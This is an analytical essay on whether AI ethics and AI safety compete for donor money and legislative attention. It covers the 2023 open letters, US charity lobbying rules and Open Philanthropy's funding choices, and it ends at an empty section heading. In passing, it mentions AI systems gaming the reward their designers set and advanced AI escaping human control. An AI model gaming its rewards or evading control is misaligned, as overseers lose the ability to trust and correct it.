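# Do AI Ethics and AI Safety Compete for Philanthropic Money and Policymakers' Attention?

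## What are AI ethics and AI safety, and what do both need from funders and governments?

AI ethics and AI safety are two communities of researchers and advocates who want governments and companies to reduce harm from artificial intelligence (AI). AI ethics works on present harms, those caused by AI systems already in use, such as discrimination, surveillance, labour abuses and concentrated corporate power. AI safety works on catastrophic risk, the risk that advanced systems cause mass death or a lasting loss of human control, whether through misuse, accident or the systems' own behaviour. The extreme case is existential risk, the risk of human extinction or an equally permanent loss. Both communities consist largely of academics and nonprofit organisations. They have little to sell and cannot pass laws, so they need donors to fund them and officials to listen to them.

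### The two communities and their demands

The Algorithmic Justice League, a US nonprofit that combines research with art and campaigning, is a typical AI ethics organisation. One of its campaigns urges air travellers to refuse the face scans that US airport security is expanding. Data & Society and the AI Now Institute, two research institutes, press for regulation of AI in workplaces, welfare offices and courts. Facial recognition is a useful example of a present harm because its victims can be identified. *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*, from the Federation of American Scientists, describes the case of Christopher Gatlin, who spent 17 months in jail for an assault he did not commit after software matched his face to the suspect's. It counts at least nine documented wrongful arrests of this kind in the United States as of March 2026, most of them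 of Black people.

The policy demands follow from such cases. Some groups want to ban particular uses of AI. The ACLU of New Jersey's *We’ve Called for a Total Ban on the Use of Facial Recognition*, for example, calls for an end to police use of the technology. Others want rules and inspections. The AI Civil Rights Act, which Senator Ed Markey and several members of the House reintroduced in December 2025, would forbid companies from offering or using algorithms that discriminate by race, sex or another protected characteristic. It would also require independent audits and let people appeal an AI system's decision to a human, according to the Boston public broadcaster GBH (2025). The Office of Senator Markey published one endorsement that names hiring software that screens out qualified Black applicants as a target of the bill.

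On the safety side, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, gives its mission in its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) as reducing "societal-scale risk" through research, advocacy and field-building, which means recruiting and training people for the work. The most common safety demand is that the most capable models be tested before release, and heads of AI companies now make it too. According to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026), in July 2026 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a federally overseen, industry-funded body to do the testing, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for mandatory safety tests. A stronger demand is that governments be able to stop dangerous training before a model exists. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit best known for its open letters, asked in *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) for a government moratorium if companies would not pause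 voluntarily. Its 2025 statement sought a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists agree that it can be done safely and the public supports it.

An audit of hiring software examines one use of AI, even if the program is simple, while a test for catastrophic risk examines the most capable models, regardless of how customers use them. A single law can require both, but they need different expertise and often different regulators.

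The communities also have different origins. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, trace AI safety to thinkers such as Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who asked what would happen if machines became more intelligent than people. A later paper, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, turned this concern into engineering problems, such as how to stop a system from gaming the reward its designers set. Many of the field's early funders and staff came from effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most cost-effective ways to do good. AI ethics draws on critical theory, applied ethics and the social study of science. Its researchers tend to see a discriminatory algorithm as a product of the institutions that built it and the historical inequality reflected in its data, so they consider a purely technical fix insufficient.

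Roytburg and Miller also tried to measure how separate the two fields are. They collected 6,442 papers on either subject from twelve AI conferences between 2020 and 2025, sorted them by whether they matched safety keywords, ethics keywords or both, and mapped who wrote with whom. The literatures were almost equal in size, with 2,874 papers purely on safety, 2,959 purely on ethics and 609 mixed. Of the collaborations, 83.1% joined authors in the same category, and 5% of the papers accounted for more than 85% of the links between the two fields. However, keywords are a crude way to classify research, and among the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, 51% had matched terms from both lists. Conference papers also leave out most of the advocates, who make much of the case for laws and funding. The study is good evidence that the two research networks are separate, but weaker evidence that each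 person in them belongs to one side.

Both labels are used loosely. According to ITPro Today's *Doomsday to Utopia* (2023), "AI safety" used to refer to practical problems such as keeping self-driving cars from crashing. *AI safety* (2020), a quantitative survey of the research, counted fairness, privacy and even AI ethics among the field's areas. Safety also covers present concerns, including malicious use of today's models. Ethics covers more than bias. An essay in Scientific American listed wage theft by management software, deepfake pornography and misinformation among the present harms that deserve attention. Some organisations work on both ethics and safety. In October 2023 Encode Justice, a youth advocacy group, and the Future of Life Institute jointly proposed three US policies against "current and future harms of AI". By September 2026, a guide for the US broadcaster NPR, *The AI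 safety debate is confusing* (McQue, 2026), described a range of competing voices and ideologies instead of two opposing sides.

### What they need, and how fast the supply can grow

Both communities want grants, expert staff, time in legislative committees, space in bills and seats at the meetings where officials take advice. The supply of each can grow, but at very different speeds.

Grants can grow fastest, because a rich donor can double a programme within a year and a new donor can bring money that no AI organisation had before. This funding is also unstable, because donors can leave just as quickly.

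Expert staff take longer to develop, because someone who understands both machine learning and how to draft a statute has usually spent years on one and then some time on the other. A sudden rise in grants may therefore at first only raise salaries or move people between employers. Experts also move in and out of government. FAccT, the Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency, is the main meeting of AI ethics researchers. The listed speakers at one of its policy sessions included Sorelle Friedler, formerly of the White House science office, and Sarah Myers West, a former adviser on AI at the Federal Trade Commission.

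Committee time hardly grows in the short run. A US Congress lasts two years, its committees can hold only so many hearings and votes, and a bill that has not passed by the end has to start again. FedScoop's *Lawmakers call for civil rights offices at agencies* reports that the BIAS Act, which would require a civil rights office at every federal agency that uses AI, was first introduced in 2023 and never left committee, and that its sponsors later tried again. That alone is no evidence that another AI bill took its place, since most bills of every kind stall in committee, but it does show how scarce committee time is. Committees can give AI as a whole more time only by giving something else less.

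How many provisions a bill can include depends on the votes available, and can change within a week. There is almost no limit on a bill's length, but each new provision brings its own opponents and negotiations, so sponsors drop some provisions to save the others.

The number of seats at a meeting is fixed on the day because the host has already chosen the room and the guest list. Over a year or two, officials can hold more meetings or larger ones, though a larger meeting gives each guest less time to speak.

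### How a US foundation can lawfully affect policy

US tax law restricts which organisations may spend money on which kinds of persuasion. *Tax-Exempt Organizations Under Internal Revenue Code Section 501(c)* (Chung, 2025), a Congressional Research Service guide for Congress, sets out the rules. Charities fall under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code. Their donors can deduct gifts from taxable income, but the charities may do only a limited amount of lobbying and may take no part in election campaigns. Some charities are private foundations, which get their money from a few sources, often a single family. The rest are public charities, which have broader support and include most think tanks and research institutes.

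These rules define "lobbying" narrowly, as contacting legislators, or urging the public to contact them, to support or oppose legislation. Testimony that a legislature has officially requested and contact with executive agencies on matters other than legislation generally do not count. Nonpartisan research is also exempt, and it may advocate a position under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Propaganda influencing legislation* (2012), provided that it presents the facts fully and fairly enough for readers to reach their own conclusion. A foundation can therefore pay for a report concluding that police should not use facial recognition, or that a regulator should license large AI models, and send it to members of Congress.

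Public charities may also lobby directly, within limits. A charity can choose to have the tax authorities judge its lobbying by how much it spends. Its limit is then 20% of the first $500,000 of its annual spending, 15% of the second $500,000, 10% of the third and 5% of the remainder, up to a ceiling of $1 million. A charity that spends $1.5 million a year could spend $225,000 of that on lobbying, and one would need a budget of $17 million to reach the ceiling. The limit for appeals to the general public is a quarter as high. Spending above these limits is taxed at 25%, and a charity that habitually exceeds them by half loses its tax exemption. Fewer than 2% of eligible charities have chosen this option, according to a 2012 article that Chung cites. The others are subject to a vaguer standard, under which lobbying may form "no substantial part" of their activities.

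Private foundations face a stricter rule. They generally owe a 20% tax on anything they spend on lobbying, but they may fund public charities that lobby. The IRS, the US tax agency, explains in *General support grants to public charities* that a foundation owes no tax on a general grant it has not earmarked for lobbying, even if the charity later spends the money on lobbying. A grant for a particular project must not exceed the non-lobbying part of the project's budget. The Code of Federal Regulations gives the example of a $200,000 project that includes $20,000 for lobbying. A foundation can give up to $180,000 without tax, but if it pays for the whole project, it owes tax on $20,000. Because each foundation's grants are counted separately, two foundations could give $100,000 each and cover the whole project without tax, provided neither earmarked its money for lobbying.

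Organisations that mainly want to lobby can instead be set up as social welfare organisations under section 501(c)(4). These may lobby without limit for the purpose they serve, and may campaign in elections so long as that is not their primary activity, but their donors generally get no tax deduction. *Practitioner Perspectives on Using 501(c)(4) Organizations for Charitable Lobbying* (Fei and Gorovitz, 2019) lists dependence on foundation grants, and on donors who expect a deduction, among the reasons to remain a charity. To get the advantages of both forms, an advocacy group can run a charity for research and education alongside a 501(c)(4) for lobbying, an arrangement the Supreme Court noted with approval in 1983.

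Foundations can pay for people as well as publications. Some grants support fellowships, including fellowships for placed fellows, who work in a government or legislative office while an outside organisation pays their salary.

Tax-exempt organisations generally file a public annual return, Form 990, which includes information on political activity. But public charities can remove donors' names from the published version, and a 501(c)(4) does not have to name its donors on the return at all. Gifts to a private foundation are easier to trace because the names of its substantial donors are public. Lobbying totals are a poor measure of influence because they exclude research, invited testimony and much of the contact with agencies.

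### The open letters of spring 2023

For years the two communities worked mostly apart, with different priorities and few public disputes. That changed shortly after OpenAI released GPT-4, then its most capable language model. On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published a letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. More than 1,000 people signed early on, and 31,810 eventually did. AI ethics advocates would have welcomed much of the letter, which called for new regulators, independent audits, liability for harm and watermarks on synthetic media. It also included the question of whether humanity should develop "nonhuman minds that might eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us".

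The letter's references included "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the harms of large language models and one of the best-known works in AI ethics. Its listed authors, Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, responded on 31 March. Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research* reported that they agreed with several of the letter's recommendations but thought "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them. *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, published by DAIR, the research institute Gebru founded, asked regulators to focus on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour practices. In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, Mitchell said, "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have." She also objected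 that the letter's priorities served supporters of the institute behind it, which counted the Musk Foundation as a major donor. On 3 April, Data & Society's *AI Harms Are Already Here* (2023) called for regulation based on people's rights, starting from a blueprint the White House had published the previous October.

The quarrel widened on 30 May, when the Center for AI Safety released a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Goudarzi (2023) counted more than 350 signatories, including Sam Altman of OpenAI and Hassabis. According to DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), the preamble explained that people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that a succinct statement might open up discussion. The accompanying press release added that governments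 and companies must also address the harms people already feel, but the sentence the executives signed, which spread more widely, did not mention those harms.

In June the executive committee of FAccT responded with its own statement on the harms of AI systems "of all levels of complexity and capability". The committee told policymakers that the tools for a safer future already existed and urged them to put those tools to use. By this point many in AI ethics were arguing openly that talk of extinction distracted governments from present harms. Yet the more than 250 signatories included AI safety researchers, such as Haydn Belfield of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House science office, which had issued the blueprint, also signed. VentureBeat reported that, after sharing the statement, Nelson cited a working group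 on AI policy, which held that present-day harms and "uncertain hazards and risks on the horizon" both warranted urgent attention.

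## How could concern about one AI risk take resources from another?

By the summer of 2023, "distraction" had become the standard criticism of warnings about human extinction from AI, but critics often mean different things by it. Some mean that newspapers print the wrong stories, others that executives are deliberately changing the subject. The version that matters for donors and policymakers is crowding out, the claim that AI ethics receives less money, staff time or legislative attention than it would have if concern about catastrophic risk had not grown. The rival hypothesis, agenda expansion, is that alarm about AI increases the total that donors and governments devote to the subject, so both communities can gain at once.

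### The distraction argument

Joy Buolamwini, the founder of the Algorithmic Justice League, said in October 2023 that treating hypothetical existential harms as more important than existing ones "shifts the flow of valuable resources and legislative attention". Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University who co-wrote the White House blueprint on AI and people's rights, thought Congress in particular could not attend to both. In Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, published the same month, he described a feeling that there would be only "one shot" at a law before Congress lost interest.

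Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues (2023) make the fullest version of this argument in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, an essay in the magazine Noema. They argue that governments pass only so many laws a year, researchers can study only so many risks, and funders have to choose. They also argue that people take cues from one another about what deserves attention, so public debate gathers around a few subjects, and a threat as severe as extinction is likely to be one of them.

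People outside AI ethics also make this argument. One of the essay's four authors is a vice president at Google, and in November 2023 Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, warned against letting speculative predictions crowd out "proximate challenges". Companies that would have to submit their most advanced models for testing have their own reasons to prefer other topics.

Critics were still making this argument in autumn 2026. In September the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus responded to a television interview in which a former Anthropic employee said that humanity might not survive the next five years. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026), Marcus wrote that AI was already causing harm and that the constant focus on the end of the world had made the situation worse. In October Timnit Gebru accused Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei of marketing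 their systems as superintelligent "instead of discussing faulty, unreliable systems" (Democracy Now!, *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight*, 2026).

None of these critics sets the argument out step by step, but as a claim about resources it needs something like the following.

Premise 1 (scarcity): In the short run, the total amount of the resource is fixed.

Premise 2 (common pool): AI ethics and AI safety both draw on that total.

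Premise 3 (displacement): What AI safety gains comes from AI ethics and not from unrelated topics.

Premise 4 (harm): The loss makes things worse for people whom AI systems are harming.

Conclusion: Growing concern about catastrophic risk leaves those people worse off.

If the premises were only partly true, they would still support a weaker conclusion. The resource could grow, but more slowly than demand for it, and AI safety could take only part of its gain from AI ethics. But if any premise is completely false for a resource, the argument fails for that resource.

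### How scarce is attention?

*The Rise and Fall of Social Problems* (Hilgartner and Bosk, 1988), a sociology paper, treats public attention as a scarce resource. Each public arena, such as the press or a legislature, has a "carrying capacity", a limit on how many problems it can deal with at a time, and a problem needs sustained drama to keep its place. On this model, extinction has an obvious advantage over a biased hiring program because it is more dramatic. But the model also suggests a way that concern about extinction could help AI ethics. Success in one arena leads to growth in others, as when a newspaper story leads to a hearing and the hearing produces more stories. If alarm about extinction brings reporters and committee staff to AI for the first time, some of them may go on to look at facial recognition.

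Bryan Jones and Frank Baumgartner, political scientists who have studied how the US government divides its attention, note that a legislature can work on many subjects at once by assigning them to committees, but that the full chamber and its leaders take up major questions more or less one at a time. The shortage of attention is therefore fairly mild at hearings and severe at floor votes, a difference the distraction argument usually leaves out.

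Committees can also turn to a new subject quickly. Only two congressional hearings mentioned "coronavirus" in all of 2019, but five did in January 2020 alone. A pandemic is an extreme case, but it illustrates that committees' total time is limited, while the time they can give to any one subject is not fixed.

Counting hearings can overstate how much Congress learns from them. Lewallen, Theriault and Jones (2021) analysed close to 22,000 committee hearings from 1971 to 2010 to see how committees process information. They found that the supply of good information had declined rapidly in some policy areas, while others were much less affected. LegBranch's *Evaluating Congress's information processing capacity* explains that this kind of research looks at the number of witnesses and at a hearing's purpose and stance. A committee could hold twice as many hearings on discrimination by AI and learn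 little more about it if each hearing had fewer witnesses or members had already made up their minds.

In 2023, a spokesperson for the think tank RAND rejected the charge of distraction, telling Politico that analysts can and should discuss catastrophic risks at the same time as AI's other effects. RAND had received money for work on AI risk from Coefficient Giving (called Open Philanthropy until November 2025), the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety. The reply is fair for analysts, since a new grant can pay for more of them, but Venkatasubramanian was talking about Congress, and grants can't add members to Congress.

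His "one shot" also implies that chances to influence Congress are scarce over the years. If Congress deals with AI once and then moves on, a community that loses the first round cannot wait for the next. So far, Congress has not lost interest. Members were still introducing AI bills in late 2025, and Senator Bernie Sanders hosted a panel on "The Existential Threat of AI" in spring 2026. But he may still be right about lawmaking, because Congress could discuss AI for a decade and pass only one major law on it.

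The assumption that resources are scarce holds well for floor votes and for seats at any one meeting. It also holds for total committee time, but not for the share spent on AI, and it is weak for grants.

### Whose loss is it?

Grants to AI safety directly reduce the money available for AI ethics only if both draw on the same limited pool, and it is far from obvious that they do. A donor who gives only out of fear of extinction would not otherwise have funded audits of welfare software, so that donor's grants to AI safety take no money directly from AI ethics. But staff at a large foundation with one budget for all its technology grants do have to choose between the two.

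In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper from the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) argue that "outsized resources" go to effective altruism and to longtermism, the view that effects on the far future should dominate our decisions. As one example of how priorities have shifted, they cite hundreds of millions of dollars in grants for AI safety research. These grants show that AI safety has rich supporters, but whether they took money from AI ethics depends on what those supporters would otherwise have funded.

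AI ethics and AI safety compete for some of the same experts and some of the same committees' time. Both communities want people who can test a machine-learning model, but a specialist in employment discrimination and a specialist in bioweapons rarely apply for the same job. In September 2023, a RAND researcher testified about existential risk, especially biological threats, to a subcommittee of the Senate's homeland security committee. It is hard to argue that the subcommittee would otherwise have spent that session on hiring software.

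Sympathetic politicians may be the resource that the AI ethics and AI safety communities share most. Senator Bernie Sanders has spent his career attacking corporate power, so critics of the technology industry would expect his support. But he hosted a panel featuring a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which warns of existential risk from AI. In *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole (with Dr. Nathalie Maréchal)*, an episode of their podcast, the prominent AI ethics researchers Bender and Hanna (2026) treated the panel as the latest step in a "descent into doomerism". A senator's staff can prepare only a few such events a year, so one on existential risk could take the place of one on the harms that AI ethics researchers study.

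Even with a fixed and common pool, the displacement premise does not follow. Suppose a legislature has *T* hours for all its work and spends *E* of them on present harms from AI, *S* on catastrophic risk and *O* on every other subject. Then

*E* + *S* + *O* = *T*.

If the total number of hours is fixed and AI safety gets ten more, AI ethics and all other subjects together must lose ten. AI ethics could lose all ten, some of them or none. It could also gain five hours if other subjects lost fifteen.

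Richards and colleagues predict that making extinction by AI a global priority would draw attention away from AI's present harms, and also from climate change, nuclear war, pandemics and migration crises. Both could happen to some degree. But for any given amount of attention that AI safety gains, the more that comes from these other problems, the less comes from AI ethics, a difficulty they don't discuss.

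Research on the news media finds that issues can compete for attention, but that one issue can also draw attention to another. Zhu (1992), in *Issue Competition and Attention Distraction*, proposed that agenda-setting is a zero-sum process and tested a mathematical model of it on three issues of the time. The issues competed, as the theory required, but the results also showed "one-way attraction", in which attention to one issue drew attention to another but not vice versa. Competition may be strongest between two answers to the same question. After the Sewol ferry sank off South Korea in 2014, the press and social media blamed both the government and the ferry's owner, and over the next four months attention to one displaced attention to the other.

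AI ethics and AI safety compete for coverage when a reporter asks what is dangerous about AI and has room for one answer. Concern about one can also bring coverage to the other. For example, a newspaper alarmed about extinction might hire a full-time AI correspondent, who then needs a new story every week and may write about AI ethics too.

### Share, level and what would have happened otherwise

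The same facts can support opposite conclusions. Suppose a committee holds 4 hearings on AI in one year, 3 of them on present harms. Alarm about catastrophic risk then spreads, and two years later the committee holds 12 hearings on AI, 6 of them on present harms. Someone who believes the distraction argument will point out that the share of AI hearings on present harms fell from 75% to 50%, while someone who rejects it will point out that the number doubled.

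Neither figure shows whether alarm about extinction crowded out AI ethics, because that depends on what would have happened without the alarm. ChatGPT would have made AI a bigger subject anyway. If the committee would otherwise have held 8 hearings on present harms, AI ethics lost 2 hearings because of the alarm, even though the number held doubled. If the committee would otherwise have stayed at 3, AI ethics gained 3 hearings, even though its share fell by 25 percentage points.

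If the committee has time for only 40 hearings a year, its 8 additional AI hearings must have replaced 8 on something else, perhaps broadband or fisheries. So even with committee time fixed, as the scarcity premise requires, both AI agendas may have grown at the expense of other subjects.

A community's share of the hearings can still matter. If the committee will write only one AI bill, its members may decide what to include partly by what they have heard about most. A community whose share falls from three quarters to half may lose influence over that bill even if it testifies twice as often.

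Nobody can observe what funders and policymakers would have done without the alarm about catastrophic AI risk, so any answer is an estimate. One method is to compare states, countries or committees where concern about catastrophe grew quickly with similar ones where it did not. Another is to check whether work on present harms slowed when the alarm began. However, the open letters of 2023 came within months of ChatGPT and GPT-4, which raised every kind of interest in AI, so their effects are hard to separate. The most convincing evidence would be a record of a choice between the two, such as a foundation closing a programme on algorithmic discrimination to pay for one on catastrophic risk, or a bill's sponsor cutting a civil rights provision to win votes for a safety provision. Even then, one foundation's choice would be weak evidence of what others did.

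### From lost attention to harm

Fewer congressional hearings on AI's present harms might leave nobody worse off, because most hearings lead to no law and many remedies for those harms do not depend on Congress. A man whom the police jail because of a mistaken face match can sue. A city can stop its police from using the software, and a regulator can enforce existing discrimination laws. Part of Gebru's complaint in October 2026 was that AI companies want to police themselves to avoid liability under existing laws. If she is right, attention from courts and regulators matters most to people being harmed, and the number of congressional hearings is a poor measure of that attention.

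But policymakers' attention can be decisive at particular moments. If a civil rights group cannot get a meeting while staff are drafting the one bill likely to pass, it may lose a protection for years. The harm premise is most plausible for this kind of loss, which is also the kind Venkatasubramanian feared.

Concern about catastrophe could also hurt people even without taking resources from other risks, because a rule written for one danger can make another harder to address. Richards and colleagues give the example of limits on the open release of AI models and training data, which make sense for preventing an AI beyond human control but may hinder efforts to make AI systems transparent or to prevent monopolies. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, similarly told Politico in 2023 that the focus on existential dangers would lead to "fundamentally inappropriate"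 policies. She named government licences for advanced AI, which she thought would entrench the largest companies. These disagreements about what the rules should say would remain even if Congress had unlimited time, so they are not evidence of crowding out.

Richards and colleagues also claim that prioritising existential risk may impair work on known harms, but that the converse is not true. If attention is as limited as they say, this cannot be right as it stands, since an hour spent on hiring software is an hour not spent on catastrophic risk. Their argument depends on another claim they make, that solving present problems such as manipulation by AI helps to prevent extinction. Many people in AI safety would reply that it does not help nearly enough, and that a pause in the development of advanced AI would do more to reduce present harms than solving present problems would do to prevent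 extinction.

### What each hypothesis predicts

For both money and attention, crowding out and agenda expansion predict different outcomes. A third possibility is that the two communities draw on separate pools and hardly affect each other. In that case, it would be a mistake to credit or blame AI safety if AI ethics grew or shrank.

| Resource | Crowding out | Agenda expansion | Separate pools |
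|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Funders of AI ethics move grants to AI safety, or increase their AI ethics budgets less than they would have done | The alarm attracts new donors, some of whom also give to AI ethics | AI ethics grants rise and fall with the priorities of their own funders |
| Staff | AI ethics groups lose people to AI safety, and an office with one AI adviser puts that person on catastrophic risk | Offices that had no AI adviser hire one, who works on both subjects | Each community trains and hires its own specialists |
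| Seats | Hosts invite AI safety researchers in place of AI ethics researchers | Hosts hold more or larger meetings and invite both | Hosts hold different meetings for different subjects |
| Laws | Sponsors drop provisions on present harms to make room for provisions on catastrophic risk | Bills prompted by the alarm include provisions on present harms that would not have passed alone | Separate bills succeed or fail on their own merits |

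The answer may differ by resource. Crowding out would probably appear first in seats and laws and last in money, because their supplies behave differently. Survey experiments and search data can also test whether concern about one risk reduces public concern about another, though voters can worry about two risks at once far more easily than a legislature can vote on two bills at once.

The table also shows why a budget or a guest list is seldom enough on its own to tell whether one concern is crowding out the other. If an AI ethics group's income falls while AI safety grants rise, the cause could be crowding out. But the two fields could also draw on separate pools of money, and the group's main funder could have lost interest in technology. To distinguish these explanations, we would need to know where that funder's money went next.

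### The size of the risks and the motives of the companies

Calling something a distraction assumes that it deserves less attention than it gets. Someone who thinks AI has a one-in-ten chance of ending human civilisation will not see a hearing on that risk as a distraction, even if it replaces a hearing on hiring software. If they thought the chance was near zero, they would see the hearing as a waste of time even if it replaced nothing. This suggests that the dispute about distraction is largely about how big the risks are, and that the two communities would do better to argue about that.

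Richards and colleagues consider extinction by a superintelligent AI extremely unlikely because AI depends on people for its energy, chips and maintenance. They argue that an economy that could run without people would take a long time to build, and that each major step would give humans a chance to intervene. They compare the case for making extinction a priority to Pascal's wager, the argument that one should believe in God because even a small chance of eternal damnation outweighs everything else. By this reasoning, any probability above zero multiplied by an infinite loss is infinite, so the most extreme risk always takes priority. Loi and colleagues make much the same criticism of longtermism, pointing out that even a 1% chance of affecting virtually endless future generations will outweigh any concern about people alive today.

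This is a good objection to arguments that rely on tiny probabilities or the distant future, but many arguments for AI safety rely on neither. A 1% chance of killing the roughly eight billion people now alive comes to 80 million expected deaths, not counting future generations. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, more than half of whom gave at least a 10% chance to human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. Loi and colleagues object that such figures are personal judgements rather than frequencies like those of coin flips. That is true, but the belief that the risk is negligible is also a personal judgement.

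People who agree about the probabilities could still disagree about how to divide resources. Loi and colleagues hold that benefits elsewhere cannot simply outweigh violations of basic rights. Someone with that view could accept a 10% chance of catastrophe and still insist that a government owes protection now to people whom an algorithm has wrongly denied a job or a benefit. How resources should be divided is also a separate question from whether they have moved.

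Companies' motives are also a separate question. Some people suspect AI companies of spreading fear on purpose, either to make their products sound powerful or to fill newspaper space that would otherwise go to plagiarism and water use. The most popular suspicion is regulatory capture, in which companies shape the rules to suit themselves. Alexander, a blogger who has long written about AI risk, replies that experts with no stake in the companies are just as worried, and that company leaders were worried before they had companies. Amodei, for example, was discussing the dangers of superintelligence in October 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed.

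Gebru's recollections support part of this. In a conversation with Duran (2026), *The real danger of AI (w/ Timnit Gebru)*, she described asking Musk in 2015 whether climate change wasn't the real existential risk. Musk replied that climate change would not kill every human but AI could. Gebru interprets the long history of such warnings differently, as a coded message that AI will bring utopia if the right people control it and an apocalypse if anyone else does.

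Alexander gives strong evidence against the idea that companies invented the fear to sell products. This has little bearing on the argument about resources, because a sincere warning takes up as much of a committee's time as a cynical one. Richards and colleagues accept that most of the researchers raising the alarm are probably sincere, but think they have not considered the side effects.

### Cooperation without agreement

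The two communities may be able to agree about policy even if they cannot agree about the risks. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls it an "incompletely theorised agreement" when judges reach the same ruling without sharing the same principles. Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas have proposed that people worried about AI's near-term effects and people worried about its long-term effects back the policies both groups want and leave their deeper dispute unresolved. Henrik Skaug Sætra and John Danaher have urged both sides to evaluate particular risks separately from the politics of risk. An opinion article in The Hill called on Congress to set rules for advanced AI and argued that a comprehensive strategy would have to include both the ethics and risk communities.

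Richards and colleagues also want less hostility, despite their view of extinction. They regret that leading AI ethics researchers did not sign the two open letters of 2023, so the letters lacked their support and advice. They also criticise many in AI ethics for dismissing progress in AI altogether.

AI ethics and AI safety could compete less for hearings by cooperating on some that cover both present harms and catastrophic risk. A hearing on independent audits could do this, since auditors might check a model for discrimination and for dangerous abilities. In the invented example, each hearing covered only one of the two subjects. If 3 of the committee's 6 hearings on catastrophic risk also dealt properly with present harms, AI ethics would have 9 hearings instead of 6, and the committee would not need to hold any more.

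AlgorithmWatch doubts that such cooperation can go very far. Loi and colleagues say they take long-term risks seriously, including those from increasingly powerful models, and accept that safety research and accountability work could in theory inform each other. But they think cooperation fails once one side treats existential risk as a higher category than any present harm, because its calculations will then always override the other side's concerns. They would focus instead on accountability, which includes assessing how AI systems affect people's fundamental rights, investigating the working conditions of the people who train them, and testing whether chatbots give voters accurate information, as AlgorithmWatch did for elections in Germany and Switzerland. They expect this work to build institutions that can also handle later problems.

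Their argument fits a grantmaker who ranks every cause by expected value and funds only the top of the list, but it fits legislators less well. Few senators decide how to vote by calculating expected value across future generations, and a senator can support both a ban on discriminatory algorithms and safety tests for advanced models.

Agreeing on the details of a shared demand is the harder problem for cooperation. Both communities may want audits, but a bill has to specify which companies need them and what the auditors must look for. A law that covers only the most capable models does not help someone rejected by a simple hiring program. A model can also be dangerous before its developer releases it, so a law that covers only AI systems already in use may apply too late.

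## Who pays for AI safety policy work?

The largest source of money for AI safety is the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. They set up a foundation, Good Ventures. Instead of hiring grantmakers for it, they worked with the charity evaluator GiveWell to create a separate project whose research other donors could also use, as Tuna explained in a conversation published by Stanford PACS, a university centre on philanthropy. That project became Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving. It directed more than $4 billion between 2014 and November 2025, according to Coefficient Giving (2025), much of it to causes unrelated to AI, such as malaria and farm animal welfare.

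Other donors have joined, but the couple still provide most of the money. In *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*, the chief executive, Alexander Berger (2025), estimated that other donors accounted for about 15% of what the organisation raised or directed in 2024. Tuna put other donors' contribution in 2025 at over $200 million, roughly a fifth of the total of just over $1 billion that Berger (2026) gave in *2025 Letter from the CEO*.

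### Why Open Philanthropy chose AI

In May 2016, Open Philanthropy's co-founder Holden Karnofsky explained in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* why the organisation would make AI a priority. Open Philanthropy judges every cause by its importance, neglectedness and tractability (how much a donor can achieve).

On importance, Karnofsky gave at least a 10% chance that "transformative AI", meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did, would arrive within 20 years. He expected the results to be good on the whole. He thought a catastrophic accident was fairly unlikely because people would take precautions, but that the stakes outweighed the low odds. On neglectedness, he found only a few organisations working on these risks, most of them connected to effective altruism, and no other large private funder now that Elon Musk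 was concentrating on OpenAI.

He worried most about tractability, because transformative AI might be more than a century away and work on it now could easily be wasted. He answered that some technical problems were already open to research, and that philanthropy is good at supporting a small field patiently until it grows.

Karnofsky used the same criteria to rank other harms from AI lower. He expected job losses and rising inequality to develop gradually, do less extreme damage and attract more attention from others. He also mentioned surveillance, but thought most of the cause's importance came from transformative AI. So seven years before the open letters of 2023, the largest funder of AI safety had decided against concentrating on present harms.

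Karnofsky also thought that regulating AI in 2016 would probably be unhelpful or even counterproductive. He feared that people paid to study AI misuse would have an incentive to attract attention, and that this would hasten bad regulation. He still saw a case for funding credible analysis of whether and when governments should act, even if the analysts only argued against acting. In 2020 Luke Muehlhauser, who runs the organisation's grantmaking on AI governance, was still unsure whether tighter regulation in the United States and Europe would reduce or increase catastrophic risk.

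A donor with that much doubt has little reason to campaign for a particular law. It makes more sense to fund people and institutions that could later judge proposed laws. *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*, a 2025 essay by Berger and Oehlsen, describes the early strategy in similar terms: funding academic research, new policy institutions and training for people who wanted to enter the field.

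### The grants to think tanks

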